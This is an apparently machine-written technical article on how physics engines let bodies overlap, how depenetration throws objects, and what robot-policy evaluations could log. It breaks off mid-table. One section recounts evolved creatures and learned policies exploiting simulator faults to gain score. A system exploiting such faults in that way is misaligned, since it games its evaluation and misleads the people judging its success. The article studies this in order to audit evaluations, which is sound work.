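# Auditing penetration depth and contact force spikes in robot policy evaluation

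## What do overlap and contact force mean inside a physics simulator?

A robot policy is a learned controller that maps observations, such as camera images and joint angles, to the robot's actions. Researchers often test policies in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and push on each other. A rollout is one simulated run of a task, from reset to success, failure or timeout, and the standard score is the share of rollouts that succeed. Trials on a real robot take up hardware and operators and can break things, as Holiday Robotics notes in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026). The paper compares its own simulation benchmark with seven others. Six of those seven report a success rate, and none lists a force or an overlap among its metrics. Each runs on either MuJoCo or PhysX, two physics engines.

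Both engines let solid bodies sink into each other a little. Penetration depth is the distance by which two bodies that should only touch overlap, measured along the contact normal, the direction perpendicular to the touching surfaces. The engine pushes overlapping bodies apart, and occasionally the push throws an object or holds one up in a way no real contact would. A force spike is a short rise in contact force far above the level before and after it. If a spike helps the robot finish its task, the rollout still counts as a success, and a log of depth and force is the obvious way to detect this. The engine calculates both values approximately rather than measuring them, and their size depends a good deal on how that calculation works.

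### One physics step

The engine advances the world in physics steps, typically a few milliseconds long, so a single policy action spans many steps. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) divide each step into collision detection, contact force computation and time integration.

The simulator first detects collisions. A scene with n shapes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 shapes give 4,950 pairs, too many to check closely. MuJoCo first discards distant pairs with fast bounding-box tests (the broad phase), then runs a detailed geometric test on the rest (the narrow phase). For convex shapes, simulators usually use the GJK algorithm to find the distance between separated shapes and the EPA algorithm to find how deeply overlapping shapes penetrate each other.

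For each pair of nearby shapes, the engine computes a contact point, a normal and a signed separation. The separation is positive when there is a gap between the shapes, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. MuJoCo and PhysX share this convention, so a logged separation of −0.001 m is a penetration depth of 1 mm. MuJoCo places the contact point halfway between the two surfaces, though for meshes that position may be approximate.

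Next comes the contact solver, the part of the engine that computes the impulses or forces that keep bodies apart. It starts from the free velocity v_f, which the bodies would have at the end of the step if nothing touched, and corrects it:

M v_new = M v_f + Jᵀλ

M holds the masses and inertias, and J converts joint velocities into velocities at the contact points. The unknown is λ, the contact impulse: contact force summed over time, here over one step, in newton-seconds. For perfectly rigid bodies λ has to satisfy the Signorini condition:

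0 ≤ λ_N ⊥ c_N − c*_N ≥ 0

Here λ_N is the normal part of the impulse, c_N is the speed at which the contact points separate, and c*_N is a reference speed set by the engine. The ⊥ sign means that at least one of the two quantities it joins is zero. So contacts can only push, and a contact gets no push if its points are already separating faster than the reference speed.

This condition does not determine force from depth. Two rigid bodies at the same separation may press on each other with 1 N or 1,000 N, depending on what else is pushing them. Overlap affects the force because engines use it to set the reference speed, or as the input to a spring that replaces the condition, and engines differ in how they do this.

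Finally, the engine moves each body by its new velocity times the step. Suppose a 1 kg block rests on a table and the step is 2 ms. In one step, gravity alone would give the block a downward velocity of about 0.02 m/s, so the solver returns an upward impulse of about 0.02 N·s to cancel it. Dividing that impulse by the step gives the block's weight, about 9.8 N. MuJoCo works in forces and accelerations from the start, but impulse still equals force times step.

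### Why most engines let bodies overlap

In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Physx rigid body dynamics resting contact*, a user asked why objects in PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, intersect when the settings should make them just touch. The reply pointed to the manual and explained that PhysX is impulse-based, which is only part of the answer.

The engine checks for collisions only once per step. An object moving at 1 m/s covers 2 mm in a 2 ms step, so it can be clear of a wall at one check and inside it at the next. An engine could instead compute the exact moment of each impact and stop there, but Le Lidec and colleagues consider this intractable for complex scenes. Moving the bodies back to the surface after every step would also work, but the engine would have to run collision detection again. Creating contacts slightly early takes less computation. *Integration parameters*, the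 settings page for Rapier, another open-source engine, describes creating contacts before the bodies touch so that the solver can stop them at the surface.

Computing time is also limited, so most solvers approach the answer by repeated sweeps and stop before they reach it. MuJoCo's manual describes its solver as usually terminated early. The effect of stopping early depends on the scene. For typical robot models, according to MuJoCo's *Computation*, ten sweeps of projected Gauss-Seidel (a method that corrects one component or contact at a time) give a result practically indistinguishable from the exact one. But when Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000 kg cube on top of a 1 g cube, the solvers that treat contacts one by one failed to converge within 10,000 iterations, and the motion became unrealistic. No benchmark has a mass ratio of a million, but the ratio is still large when a heavy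 robot arm presses on a small screw, and NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* warns that very light objects and very unequal masses make convergence harder.

Physics engines also simplify shapes. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces each mesh with its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses it, but it still draws the original mesh. A mug's hull fills in both the cavity and the loop of the handle, so a robot finger reaching through the handle overlaps the mug in the solver but not in the rendered image. This is a false contact, an overlap that the engine reports although the original shapes do not intersect. Users can avoid it by splitting the mesh into convex pieces. PhysX can miss real overlaps when it represents a mesh by a signed distance field, a grid of stored distances to the surface. If the grid is too coarse, thin parts of the mesh do not collide, and the bodies overlap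 without the engine reporting it.

Some of the overlap is deliberate. MuJoCo's developers consider soft contact as legitimate an approximation to reality as rigid contact, because all materials deform and engineers usually make the contacting parts of a robot soft. Simulators also allow overlap for numerical reasons. According to Rapier's page, softer contacts allow more penetration under load, while harder ones feel more correct but may jitter.

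### The contact rules of the main engines

Physics engines respond to overlap in different ways. The table covers MuJoCo and PhysX; ODE and Bullet, two older open-source engines; Drake, a robotics toolkit; Newton, a newer open-source engine built on NVIDIA's Warp library; and incremental potential contact, a method from computer graphics. In the table, δ is the penetration depth and Δt is the physics step.

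| Rule | Engines | Core formula | Role of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft constraint | MuJoCo, Genesis | reference acceleration = −b v − k r | settles where virtual spring and load balance |
| Separation within a step, up to a speed limit | PhysX | separating speed = min(δ/Δt, v_max) | error to remove at once |
| Error reduction | ODE, Bullet | separating speed = ERP · δ/Δt | error to remove bit by bit |
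| Pressure field | Drake, Newton | force = ∫ p dA | source of the force |
| Incremental potential contact | graphics and soft-body solvers | energy = −(s − ŝ)² ln(s/ŝ) | impossible |

MuJoCo's rule takes the most unpacking. For a single contact direction, the modelling guide of MuJoCo gives the approximate equation

a_c + d (b v + k r) = (1 − d) a_u

where a_c is the acceleration that results, a_u is the acceleration without any contact force, v is the velocity and r the separation. The constants b and k are the damping and stiffness of a virtual spring. The impedance d lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a mixing ratio: a share d of the motion follows the spring, and the rest carries on as though the contact were absent. By default users set b and k indirectly, through a time constant T and a damping ratio ζ:

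b = 2 / (d_w T), k = d(r) / (d_w² T² ζ²)

Here d_w is the impedance at the far side of a thin soft layer. The defaults are T = 0.02 s and ζ = 1 (a return without bounce), with the impedance rising from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first millimetre. If the impedance is constant, a body comes to rest at the depth

δ = a_u (1 − d) T² ζ²

With a_u set to gravitational acceleration and d = 0.9, the depth is about 0.4 mm. The formula doesn't include mass, so a 10 g block and a 10 kg block, each resting under its own weight, sink equally deep. On a real cushion, the heavier block would sink further. Depth in MuJoCo is therefore a poor measure of load across different bodies.

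The same guide offers a second format, in which the user enters stiffness and damping directly, and recommends it for fitting a simulator to measured data. Other engines have adopted the first format. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* follows MuJoCo's convention, and Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that Newton, when it uses MuJoCo as its solver, converts its own contact stiffness and damping into MuJoCo's time constant and damping ratio. If the stiffness or damping is zero or negative, MuJoCo's defaults apply, so a stiffness of zero in a Newton scene file does not mean that the contact has no stiffness.

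In the idealised form shown in the table, the PhysX solver simply aims for a separating speed that clears the overlap within one step. A depenetration limit, v_max, caps that speed. Without the cap, a 5 mm overlap and a 5 ms step call for 1 m/s, and halving the step doubles the speed. NVIDIA's tuning advice includes lowering this limit. Epic Games documents a similar setting for Chaos, Unreal's physics engine, in *Physics Settings in the Unreal Engine Project Settings*. Zero means no maximum, and any other value improves stability but leaves objects overlapping for longer.

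ODE and Bullet correct overlap over several steps. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the general method, called Baumgarte correction, which adds a term proportional to the penetration depth to the reference speed. The coefficient of this term is ERP/Δt, where Δt is the time step and the error reduction parameter (ERP) is the fraction of the current overlap that the engine is set to remove in one step. With an ERP of 0.2 and no other forces acting, about a tenth of the overlap is left after ten steps. MuJoCo's developers describe their spring as similar in spirit, except that it changes the optimisation problem that determines the force instead of adding to the force directly.

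Compliant contact instead treats overlap as a stand-in for deformation. In its simplest form, the normal force is f = k δ (1 + c δ̇), a spring force that damping increases as the bodies approach and reduces as they separate. The pressure field model extends this from a point to an area. Each body has an imaginary pressure that rises from zero at the surface towards the interior, the contact patch lies where the two pressures are equal, and the force is the pressure summed over that patch. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) cites this model, by Elandt, Drumwright and colleagues, alongside Hertz's 1882 study of touching elastic bodies and Hunt and Crossley's 1975 work on damping in impacts. Drake and Newton both offer it as hydroelastic contact. *HolidayFactory 1.0* extends Newton's version with further laws for pressure, damping and friction, and uses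 the patches to simulate the tactile skin on a robot's hand, which a single contact point could not do.

Incremental potential contact does not allow overlap. Surfaces closer than a small distance ŝ repel each other through an energy that grows without bound as the gap s shrinks to zero, and the solver shortens any trial motion that would carry one surface through another. Penetration depth in such a simulator is therefore always zero, however hard the robot squeezes. A harder squeeze produces a smaller gap and a larger repelling force instead.

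### Contact offset, rest offset and margin

Most engines start handling a contact before the surfaces meet, and some bring bodies to rest at a distance other than zero. So "overlap" can mean either the geometric overlap of the shapes or the constraint violation that the solver is meant to remove.

NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* defines two PhysX settings for each shape, the contact offset and the rest offset. The engine generates contacts once two shapes are closer than the sum of their contact offsets, which is 4 cm at the default of 0.02 m per shape. Two stacked bodies come to rest at a separation equal to the sum of their rest offsets. A positive sum leaves a visible air gap, and a negative sum leaves a permanent overlap, which is useful when the collision shape is slightly larger than the drawn one. Between the contact distance and the rest distance, the force rises smoothly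 as the bodies approach, and it grows further below the rest distance. A PhysX log can therefore contain a real contact force at a positive separation even when nothing is wrong.

Omniverse, NVIDIA's simulation platform, has different defaults. According to NVIDIA, it sets the contact offset based on the shape's size and sets a rigid body's rest offset to zero.

MuJoCo has two settings, the margin and the gap, that determine when it lists a contact and when it applies force. The margin inflates the surface of a shape, and forces begin when the separation falls below the summed margins of the pair. MuJoCo computes the violation as separation minus margin, so with a positive margin the force starts before the shapes overlap. The gap is an extra band outside the margin in which the engine lists a contact but applies no force. A count of listed contacts will therefore include some that exert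 no force.

The meanings of "margin" and "gap" have changed between MuJoCo versions, so a published margin means little without the engine version. In an older version of MuJoCo's modelling guide, the contact margin is the larger of the two shapes' margins, not their sum, and the force starts at margin minus gap. If both shapes have a margin of 10 mm and a gap of 5 mm, the force begins at a separation of 5 mm under the older rule and 20 mm under the current one.

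### What each contact model gives up

The contact rules above cover only the normal force, but a full contact model also has to handle friction. In their comparison of contact models, Le Lidec and colleagues take the standard for rigid contact to be the Signorini condition, Coulomb's law (friction cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the normal force, and this limit is the same in all directions) and the maximum dissipation principle (friction acts directly opposite to the sliding). Together, these laws form a nonlinear complementarity problem, which is hard to solve, so most engines drop at least one of them.

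| Model | Engines | Signorini condition | Coulomb's law | Maximum dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity (LCP) | ODE, Bullet, PhysX, DART | kept | given up | given up |
| Cone complementarity (CCP) | MuJoCo, Drake | given up | kept | kept |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | kept | kept | given up |
| Nonlinear complementarity (NCP) | research solvers | kept | kept | kept |

The consequences are visible even when a cube slides on a plane. The linear model replaces the round cone of possible friction forces with a four-sided pyramid, which biases the force toward the pyramid's corners and makes the cube drift sideways. The cone model lets a sliding contact have a normal force and a separating speed at the same time, so the cube bounces and its energy differs visibly from the analytical solution. RaiSim reduces that energy error but dissipates less power than it should. Only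 the full problem comes close to the expected curve, but its solvers have weaker guarantees of finding an answer, or none.

The cone model's fault matters most to someone reading penetration depths. It makes rigid bodies interact at a distance of Δt · μ · (sliding speed), where μ is the friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.4 and a sliding speed of 0.5 m/s, that distance is 0.4 mm for a 2 ms step and 2 mm for a 10 ms step. This is a contact artifact, meaning a simulated response that no real contact would produce, and it appears only during sliding.

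Researchers disagree about whether it is a defect for a simulated object to rise slightly when pushed sideways. MuJoCo's developers reply that the objection assumes rigid contact, whereas an object that has sunk into a soft surface really would rise a little. Le Lidec and colleagues accept that the debate is open, but they object to how MuJoCo sets the softness. It uses a small fraction of a quantity computed from the masses and the geometry, and they see no physical justification for this, only that it makes the problem easier to solve. They consider Drake's way of setting softness more physical. Their argument on this point is the stronger one, at least for a scene left on default settings, because nobody has measured those defaults on the objects in the scene.

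For the comparison, Le Lidec and colleagues reimplemented the solvers in one common program, with a simpler search routine than Drake's and MuJoCo's own, so their results reflect the models more than the engines as shipped. The entry for MuJoCo also makes its default configuration look better than it is, because the default approximates the friction cone with a pyramid and users have to select the round cone themselves.

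### Why a reported force belongs to the model and the step

Suppose a 0.1 kg object moving at 1 m/s hits a wall and stops dead. Its momentum changes by 0.1 N·s in any simulator. If the solver stops it within a single step, the reported force for this same collision is 100 N with a 1 ms step and 20 N with a 5 ms step. Under a soft rule, the impact spreads over several steps, and the peak force depends on the softness instead. The step size can still affect the peak, because MuJoCo keeps the contact time constant at no less than twice the step. With the default time constant of 0.02 s, any step longer than 10 ms makes the contacts softer than specified in the scene file.

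An object's motion does not always determine how the force divides among its contact points. A cube on a plane has four contact points, and many combinations of four forces produce exactly the same motion. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated pulling such a cube sideways with a slowly growing force. While the cube stuck to the plane, solvers that work contact by contact got the motion right but reported arbitrary sideways forces at the corners, which stretched the cube and cancelled out overall. Solvers that handled all the contacts together did not show this, although Le Lidec and colleagues only observed the difference and did not prove it. They also warn that such internal forces may not match what a force sensor would measure. For a pair of rigid bodies, the total force over all contact points is therefore more trustworthy than the force reported at any one of them.

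A simulator tuned to real contacts can reproduce a motion fairly well with a contact parameter that doesn't describe any real material. In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) fitted six common models to a set of recorded impacts. They found a limit on how well models of this kind could perform on the task, and the fitted parameters were difficult to interpret physically.

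The impulse summed over a whole collision is more reliable than the peak force, because under any of these rules it must equal the object's change in momentum, minus the contribution of gravity and other forces. In PhysX, however, users can rescale the masses of two bodies for one contact, and NVIDIA warns that the reported impulse then refers to the rescaled masses and may not match the change in momentum.

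## How can a simulated robot get force out of overlap?

A real ball bounces with energy it had before it landed. The ball and floor deform, briefly store that energy and return most of it. In a simulator, one body can end up inside another without any force pressing it there, because it moved too far between two collision checks or started the rollout in the wrong place. The engine may also report an overlap that doesn't exist. In each case, the contact solver pushes the bodies apart. This correction, called depenetration, can add energy that nothing in the scene supplied.

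### From depth to speed

Suppose two bodies overlap by a depth d, and the engine removes the whole overlap in one physics step of length h. The bodies have to move apart by d in the time h, so their separating speed is

v = d / h

Removing a 21.5 mm overlap in one 4 ms step requires the bodies to separate at 5.4 m/s. The contact cannot pull them back once the overlap is gone, so they leave at roughly that speed.

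The lighter body gets most of the separation speed. If two free bodies separate along the line through their centres, conservation of momentum gives a body of mass m a share M/(m + M) of the speed, where M is the other body's mass. A 10 g can in a 500 g basket gets 98%. To bring the can to that speed within 4 ms, the solver has to apply a mean force of about 13 N, more than 130 times the can's weight. For a fixed penetration depth, halving the time step quadruples this force.

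The free energy is easier to see if the engine models contact as a spring. A spring of stiffness k compressed by d returns ½kd² of energy, and in reality something must first do that much work to compress it. In simulation, a body moving at speed u can travel up to uh into another body, where h is the time step, before the engine detects the overlap. It meets no resistance over that distance, so the spring can release up to ½k(uh)² of energy that nothing put in. This limit grows with the square of the time step, so a robot that slams into things can gain more energy when the time steps are coarse.

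A soft contact spreads the removal over several steps. For a deep overlap under MuJoCo's default damping, with no other forces acting, the contact equation reduces to a damped spring with time constant T. The body's highest speed is then

v = d / (eT), with e ≈ 2.718

and the body reaches it after a time T. With the default T of 20 ms, the same 21.5 mm overlap gives about 0.4 m/s, reached over five steps of 4 ms. PhysX can get a similar result with a depenetration limit. At a limit of 1 m/s, the engine needs 21.5 ms to clear the overlap instead of 4 ms.

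### A can leaves a basket at 22 m/s

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX with a 4 ms step. The paper's auditing plugin, SimuGuard, stores the state of every body after each physics step. In one rollout, the LingBot-VA policy placed a 10 g can inside a basket and let go. At one step, PhysX reported no overlap between the can and the basket. At the next, it reported 27.5 mm of overlap, although the two shapes were not touching. Within that step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no robot link touched it.

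The can gained 2.4 J, enough to lift it about 24 m. The average force on it during the step was about 54 N, about 550 times its weight. The can flew out of the basket and the benchmark recorded a failure. A video of the rollout shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the launch happened between two camera frames. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions and had the engine remove the overlap over several steps, the rollout passed the benchmark's success check.

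For this overlap, d/h is 6.9 m/s, less than a third of the recorded speed, so the formula gives the scale of the effect, not an upper bound. This rollout is the most violent that Zhou and colleagues recorded on the task. LingBot-VA had such an event in 37 rollouts of the task. The can's biggest jump in speed within one step was 0.53 m/s in the mildest of these, 5.7 m/s in the median rollout and 21.6 m/s in this one. Across all 99 events in those rollouts, the median overlap was 21.5 mm and the can's velocity changed by 4.36 m/s, fairly close to the formula's 5.4 m/s.

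### The same can, without a robot

To find out what determines the speed, Zhou and colleagues removed the robot from the scene. They placed the can inside the basket at 300 poses near the recorded one, each with a random orientation, and released it from rest. The overlaps were real, and at least 5 mm deep in 288 of the poses. Each run lasted half a second. The can counted as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and got at least 4 cm away. PhysX and MuJoCo used the same collision shapes, masses and 4 ms time step. In the table, removal time is the initial overlap divided by the exit speed.

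| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed | Distance | Removal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can of 100 g instead of 10 g | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration limit 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration limit 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm | 169 ms |
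| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm | 10.6 ms |

A can ten times heavier still flies out nine times in ten. This roughly matches the formula for sharing momentum, which reduces the can's share from 98% to 83% and would lower its exit speed from 8.77 m/s to about 7.5 m/s. Raising the solver's iterations, a common remedy for unstable contacts, nearly doubled the exit speed, pushing it further above d/h. Only the depenetration limit helped much. Even with the limit at 1 m/s, the can counted as thrown in 65% of poses, but it typically travelled 10 cm instead of a metre and a half.

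MuJoCo's advantage comes largely from its softness setting. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the time constant to 8 ms, the minimum MuJoCo accepts with a 4 ms step, it threw the can in 42% of poses. With the check on that minimum switched off, even shorter time constants made the scene diverge. The soft-contact formula correctly predicts that a shorter time constant removes overlap faster, but it underestimates the speed. For a time constant T, it predicts a removal time of eT. This gives 54 ms at the default setting, where the measured time was 38.6 ms, and 22 ms at the shorter setting, where it was 10.6 ms. The formula describes a single contact point, whereas the can consists of 22 convex pieces and the basket of 54.

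Exit speed rises less regularly with depth than d/h predicts. With RoboTwin's settings, the median exit speed in PhysX was 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s for overlaps of 10 mm or more. The formula gives 2.5 m/s at 10 mm, so in this scene PhysX separates shallow overlaps much more slowly than it would by removing them in one step. Under MuJoCo's defaults, or with either depenetration limit in PhysX, the median stayed between 0.14 and 1.5 m/s at every depth.

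Zhou and colleagues also pushed the can straight down into the basket's floor and added Bullet to the comparison:

| Engine and setting | From 10 mm | From 20 mm |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 0.04 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.24 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
| Bullet, default | 0.26 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Bullet, error reduction parameter 0.8 | 2.63 m/s | 10.22 m/s |

Bullet's overlaps are each 2 mm deeper than stated because each shape has a 1 mm margin. Even so, Bullet behaves almost exactly like MuJoCo at default settings, though changing one parameter makes it react more violently than PhysX. At 10 mm of overlap, PhysX reacts the most gently of the three. The 10 mm threshold applies to one can, one basket and one step length, and using it for another scene would require a similar test.

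Soft contact can limit how fast objects are pushed apart, even when the reported penetration depth is far too large. In LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo with a 2 ms step, the engine once reported that a mug was 242.8 mm deep in a plate inside a microwave, with a force of 412 N. MuJoCo's own distance query gave an overlap of 1.4 mm. Removing 242.8 mm in one step would take a speed of 121 m/s, but the mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s, though that rollout still failed.

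### Launching, holding, passing through and sticking

Launching is by far the best measured way for overlap to affect a task, and it can happen without a false contact. In one of 13 difficult test scenes that Zhou and colleagues ran in three simulators, a heavy cube landed on a light one. In PhysX the cubes really overlapped, by up to 32 mm, and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s, almost five times the speed that free fall could explain. In MuJoCo and in Rigid IPC, a simulator that rules out overlap, no body in that scene went much above 3 m/s.

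Objects can also launch at the start of a rollout. Of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states, 650 place objects inside the floor or the table. In one of them, a bottle of salad dressing starts 37.7 mm deep in the floor and leaves at 1.38 m/s, a milk carton starts 34.8 mm deep and leaves at 1.27 m/s, and a soup can starts 23.6 mm deep and leaves at 0.86 m/s. Depth divided by speed is about 27 ms for all three, so speed is proportional to depth here. The objects land and come to rest before the policy takes its first action.

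Overlap can also help a robot hold an object. Two fingers pressing from opposite sides, each with normal force N, can carry a mass m as long as 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the friction coefficient. On a real robot, the motor limits N. In a simulator with compliant contact, N grows with penetration depth. If the simulated fingers follow their commanded positions without a realistic force limit, a policy can get more grip by closing them further into the object. Fingers that have sunk in may also block the object from sliding in directions where real fingers would resist only through friction.

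*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which covers robot hands, their simulators and their evaluation, reports that hardly any learned policy that reacts to feedback comes with a penetration figure, and none with one measured in the simulation the policy ran in. Penetration is checked more often elsewhere. Programs that generate grasps reject those that penetrate too deeply, and datasets of hands holding objects report depth and intersection volume. One paper it discusses reports zero penetration inside the simulator, where the meshes are simplified, but takes its published figure from a single frame re-measured on the full-resolution object mesh and original hand mesh. DexTrack, a system that tracks recorded hand motions, applies its depth limit only to the input motions and presents its tolerance of severe penetration in them as a strength. It is mechanically plausible for a simulated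 hand to hold an object by sinking its fingers into it, but how often robot policies do this is unknown.

An object can pass through a wall because the engine checks for overlap only at discrete steps. If the object moves further in one step than its own length plus the wall's thickness, it can cross without the engine detecting an overlap. It can also get through at lower speeds, because collision detection usually reports the shortest way out of an overlap. If an object of length L has entered a wall of thickness w to a depth d, it must move d to back out or L + w − d to exit on the far side. Once d exceeds (L + w)/2, the solver therefore pushes it out on the far side. For a 10 mm fingertip and a 4 mm wall, this threshold is 7 mm, which the fingertip covers in one 4 ms step at 1.75 m/s. If the solver is slow to remove overlaps, a steady push can force the fingertip through at a much lower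 speed. A low depenetration limit makes this more likely, although it helps a lot against launching.

An object may also stick to an open gripper and move with it. Zhou and colleagues found this on RoboLab, an NVIDIA benchmark that runs on PhysX. In one rollout a plate rises 10 cm with one finger of a fully open gripper, and in another a drill hangs from a finger beyond the edge of the table. A rule for detecting objects that move with open fingers flagged 179 of 4,800 rollouts. Zhou and colleagues watched 20 of those, and in 10 the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it. They attribute both faults to a different cause from the one behind RoboTwin's flying cans, and they have not fixed it. An open gripper doesn't squeeze the object, so friction from a normal grasp can't explain the hold, but nobody has shown that overlap does.

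### What evolution and reinforcement learning have found

None of the launches so far showed any sign that the policy had learned to cause them. Older literature describes simulated creatures that came to depend on errors in their physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and vary the best-scoring candidates.

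Nick Cheney and colleagues found a clear case of overlap when they evolved the bodies of soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a longer time step for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells, which made the step long enough for the bottom cells to enter the ground between two checks. The engine then pushed the cells upward to correct the overlap, and this force made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator computed the step.

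Other cases in the collection look similar but have different causes. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved jumping creatures, some of which threw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the code for collision detection and response. It may have involved depenetration, but they don't mention overlap. Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts fast enough to accumulate errors in the numerical integration, which has nothing to do with contact. In the video game NERO, evolved robots learned a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. Robert Feldt's simulated aircraft brakes exploited an arithmetic overflow. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero, and the program scored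 the landing as perfectly gentle.

These are anecdotes without logs of penetration depth or contact force, but they show that blind selection for a score is enough to find such faults, even though the creatures had no model of the physics engine.

"Box surfing," the best-known example from reinforcement learning, needs no overlap, though people often cite it as an exploit of the physics engine. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error for reward, to teach teams of simulated agents to hide from or find each other in MuJoCo. After about 380 million rounds, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues explain that an agent's movement action applies a force to the agent whether or not it stands on the ground, so an agent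 that grips the box beneath it moves the box too. The designers had written that rule into the environment.

Two other behaviours from the experiment are better candidates. Packt Hub's summary of *emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the same work, lists hiders who "abuse contact physics" to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers who run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward. A ramp forced against a wall is a likely place for a deep overlap, and depenetration would look like a sudden upward launch. This is a guess, though, because there is no record of penetration depth.

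### Recent robot policies

Recent papers on robot policies warn of such exploits more often than they document them. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) write in *ConCent* that reinforcement learning in simulation often exploits unrealistic contacts and produces policies that fail on real robots. To prevent this, they extract the order of contacts from one real demonstration and reward the policy for reproducing it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) trains a robot hand to turn a nut, and makes the simulated nut extra thick so that the policy will not learn to push hard from below. These precautions suggest that both teams expected such problems or had seen them. But neither paper, in describing its precaution, reports a measured overlap that a policy had learned to use, and such a case from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find.

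The closest measurement comes from *IndustReal* (2023), in which Tang, Lin and colleagues trained a simulated arm to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. If the simulator lets a peg sink 1 mm into the wall, the overlap exceeds the clearance, and the policy can succeed with an alignment that would jam a real peg. The team therefore computed the deepest overlap in each training rollout, discarded rollouts deeper than 1 mm, and reduced the reward of the others according to their depth. They then tested the policies in 5,000 simulated trials per training method and counted successes under different depth limits, from 0.5 mm to no limit.

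The policies trained with both measures succeeded in roughly 85 to 88% of trials under every limit. Those trained with only one measure or neither stayed below 40%, even when all successes counted. This is good evidence for paying attention to depth during training, but weak evidence that the ordinary policy had learned an exploit. A policy that relied on overlap should score well when every success counts and badly when only those with shallow overlap count, but this one scored badly both ways. Tang and colleagues say that an agent can exploit inaccurate collisions to gain reward, but they cite earlier work for this claim.

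### Noise, accident and exploit

The cases above call for three separate terms. Solver noise is the small variation in overlap and force that approximate contact solving leaves in a sound rollout. The 0.4 mm overlap between a resting block and a table under MuJoCo's default settings is solver noise, because the contact supports the block's weight without moving it. A contact artifact is overlap or force beyond that noise, and a policy can run into one by accident, as LingBot-VA did when its can flew out of the basket.

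A behaviour is an exploit if the policy acquired it and its success depends on a contact artifact. The definition does not depend on intention. Cheney's soft robots meet both conditions, because selection favoured bodies that sank into the ground and the force from the ground carried them along. Box surfing meets only the first, because Baker's seekers learned it but needed no contact artifact.

A rollout's success can depend on an artifact even if the policy never learned to cause one. A can that is ejected from the basket sometimes lands back in it, and 16 of LingBot-VA's successful rollouts on that task contain an artifact. Zhou and colleagues replayed these 16 with the same recorded actions but removed the overlap more slowly, and 8 then failed. Those eight successes depended on the artifact, but nothing indicates that the policy had learned to cause it. To learn this, a policy would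 have to be rewarded during training for results in a faulty simulator, or copy demonstrations recorded in one.

Penetration depth also doesn't determine whether an overlap helps or hurts a policy. The 27.5 mm overlap that threw the can was an accident that made the policy fail, while an overlap of only 1 mm could help a policy insert pegs with half a millimetre of clearance.

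## What should an evaluation record about each contact?

A can that flies out of a basket and a peg that sinks a millimetre into its socket need different evidence. For each contact, the log needs to show which two bodies touched, at which physics step, the penetration depth and contact force the engine computed, and how both bodies moved before and after. The simulator computes all of this at every step, but benchmarks usually keep only the result of a success check on the final state.

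### Sampling at every physics step

The physics engine runs many steps for each policy action. In LIBERO and RoboCasa, a benchmark of household tasks that also runs on MuJoCo, each action spans 25 steps of 2 ms. In RoboDojo, a PhysX benchmark, it spans 10 steps of 4 ms. A log with one sample per action therefore has a 1 in 25 or a 1 in 10 chance of catching an event that lasts one step. Video at 30 frames per second captures about one in eight steps of 4 ms, so it is only slightly more likely to catch the event.

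Many events last only one step. Zhou and colleagues plotted the can's speed at every step in the 37 LingBot-VA rollouts where it was ejected. The largest jump in speed came on the same step as the overlap in 33 rollouts, and within four steps of it in the other four. One step earlier, the can's median speed was 0.15 m/s. A log with one sample per action would show the can moving slowly and then fast, with no contact to explain the change.

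An evaluator short of disk space can read the contacts at every step but save only the maxima and sums for each action. This keeps the peak but loses the order of events, which is needed to tell whether the overlap came before the motion.

### What to store

At each step, a workable log adds one row for each pair of touching bodies, one for each body, and one for the robot's inputs.

| Field | Row | Unit |
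|---|---|---|
| Step number, the two bodies, the two collision shapes at the deepest point | pair | – |
| Smallest signed separation | pair | m |
| Contact normal at that point | pair | unit vector |
| Normal impulse, as a vector sum and as a sum of magnitudes | pair | N·s |
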